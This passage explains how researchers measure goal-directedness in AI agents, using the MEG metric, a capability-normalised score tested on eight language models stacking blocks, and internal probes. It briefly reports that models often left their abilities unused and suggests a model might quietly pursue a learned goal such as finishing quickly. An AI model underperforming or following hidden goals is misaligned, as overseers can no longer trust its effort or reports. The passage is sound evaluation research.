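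The same calculation applies to the file task, where a fault in the network or the archive leaves two of four strategies working. The utility is 1 if the agent gets the file and 0 otherwise.

| Agent | Entropy within a condition (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: either strategy that works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R: any of the four at random | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| W: either strategy that fails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
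| Always the same working strategy for each fault | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Agent F and the agent with a single fixed response to each fault get the same score, so variety among equally good options doesn't affect MEG. The most varied agent, R, scores 0. W scores as high as F because reliably avoiding a goal is as predictable as reliably pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance, which would change W's score to −1.

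Unlike mutual information, MEG also handles the earlier case of the memory stick that works under both faults. For an agent that always uses the stick, MEG is $\log_2(5/3)$, or about 0.74 bits, because three of the five strategies now work under each fault and the agent always picks one of them.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed agent over a random one. An agent like F is twice as likely as R to make each of F's fitting attempts, so six independent attempts would multiply the odds in favour of F by 64. But an agent that had learned a list containing the same responses would make those attempts just as often as F, so they wouldn't change the odds between the two. MEG therefore helps with the premise about noise but doesn't show whether the agent relies on learned fallbacks.

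The score also depends on what the analyst treats as a goal. Agent X is perfectly predictable if its goal is to call the converter, and MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic agent can get the maximum score for a goal defined by its own actions. The goal should therefore be an outcome, such as the existence of a correct PDF. The score depends on the list of options too, because adding useless ones makes a successful choice look more impressive. In the grid-world experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, MEG for the stated goal fell as they enlarged the area that counted as success, since doing well then required less precise behaviour. They also warn that a goal may predict an agent's behaviour in familiar situations but not in new ones, which is another reason to vary the obstacle.

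Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address the problem of capability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses its capabilities to achieve a given goal:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average result on the task. $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the result the agent would get if it fully used its abilities, which the researchers estimate by testing the necessary skills separately. In an invented example, random choices recover from 10% of failures. An agent that recovers from 40% but has the skills to reach 70% scores 0.5. An agent that recovers from 30% and could do no better scores 1, although it succeeds less often.

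The analyst can check whether agent X is capable of other routes by asking it directly to print a web page from the browser and, in a separate test, to name ways of making a PDF without the converter. If X can do both but still calls the broken converter six times, it has relevant abilities that it isn't using. If it can do neither, its lack of variety is weak evidence about its goals.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, on tasks that involved measuring and stacking simulated blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. For example, they measured each block's height fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and often built worse towers as a result. Most of the tests used complete tasks with no deliberate failure.

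One additional test did include a failure. The agent had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a certain height, and the researchers recorded whether the agent rebuilt it or gave up. Except for the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on goal-directedness. Rebuilding the tower the same way involves no new strategy, so this test treated persistence as a sign of goal pursuit and did not consider diversity.

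Persistence is also hard to interpret. The researchers counted how often a model repeated a measurement when it was free to stop, and found that some weaker models got stuck producing the same output. They acknowledge that this test can't distinguish habit from a deliberate choice to continue. Their measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that gives up early may instead be pursuing a goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly or keeping its output short.

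Researchers can investigate further by looking inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The researchers use the probes to look for the agent's beliefs about its environment and its plans several steps ahead, then check whether its actions make sense given those beliefs and plans. In the report.pdf task, a probe might detect, before Y opens the browser, that the model represents printing as a way to produce the missing file. This would support the claim that Y chose the action for its effect, though the model could contain that information without using it to decide. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to alter the internal representation and see whether Y's choice changed.
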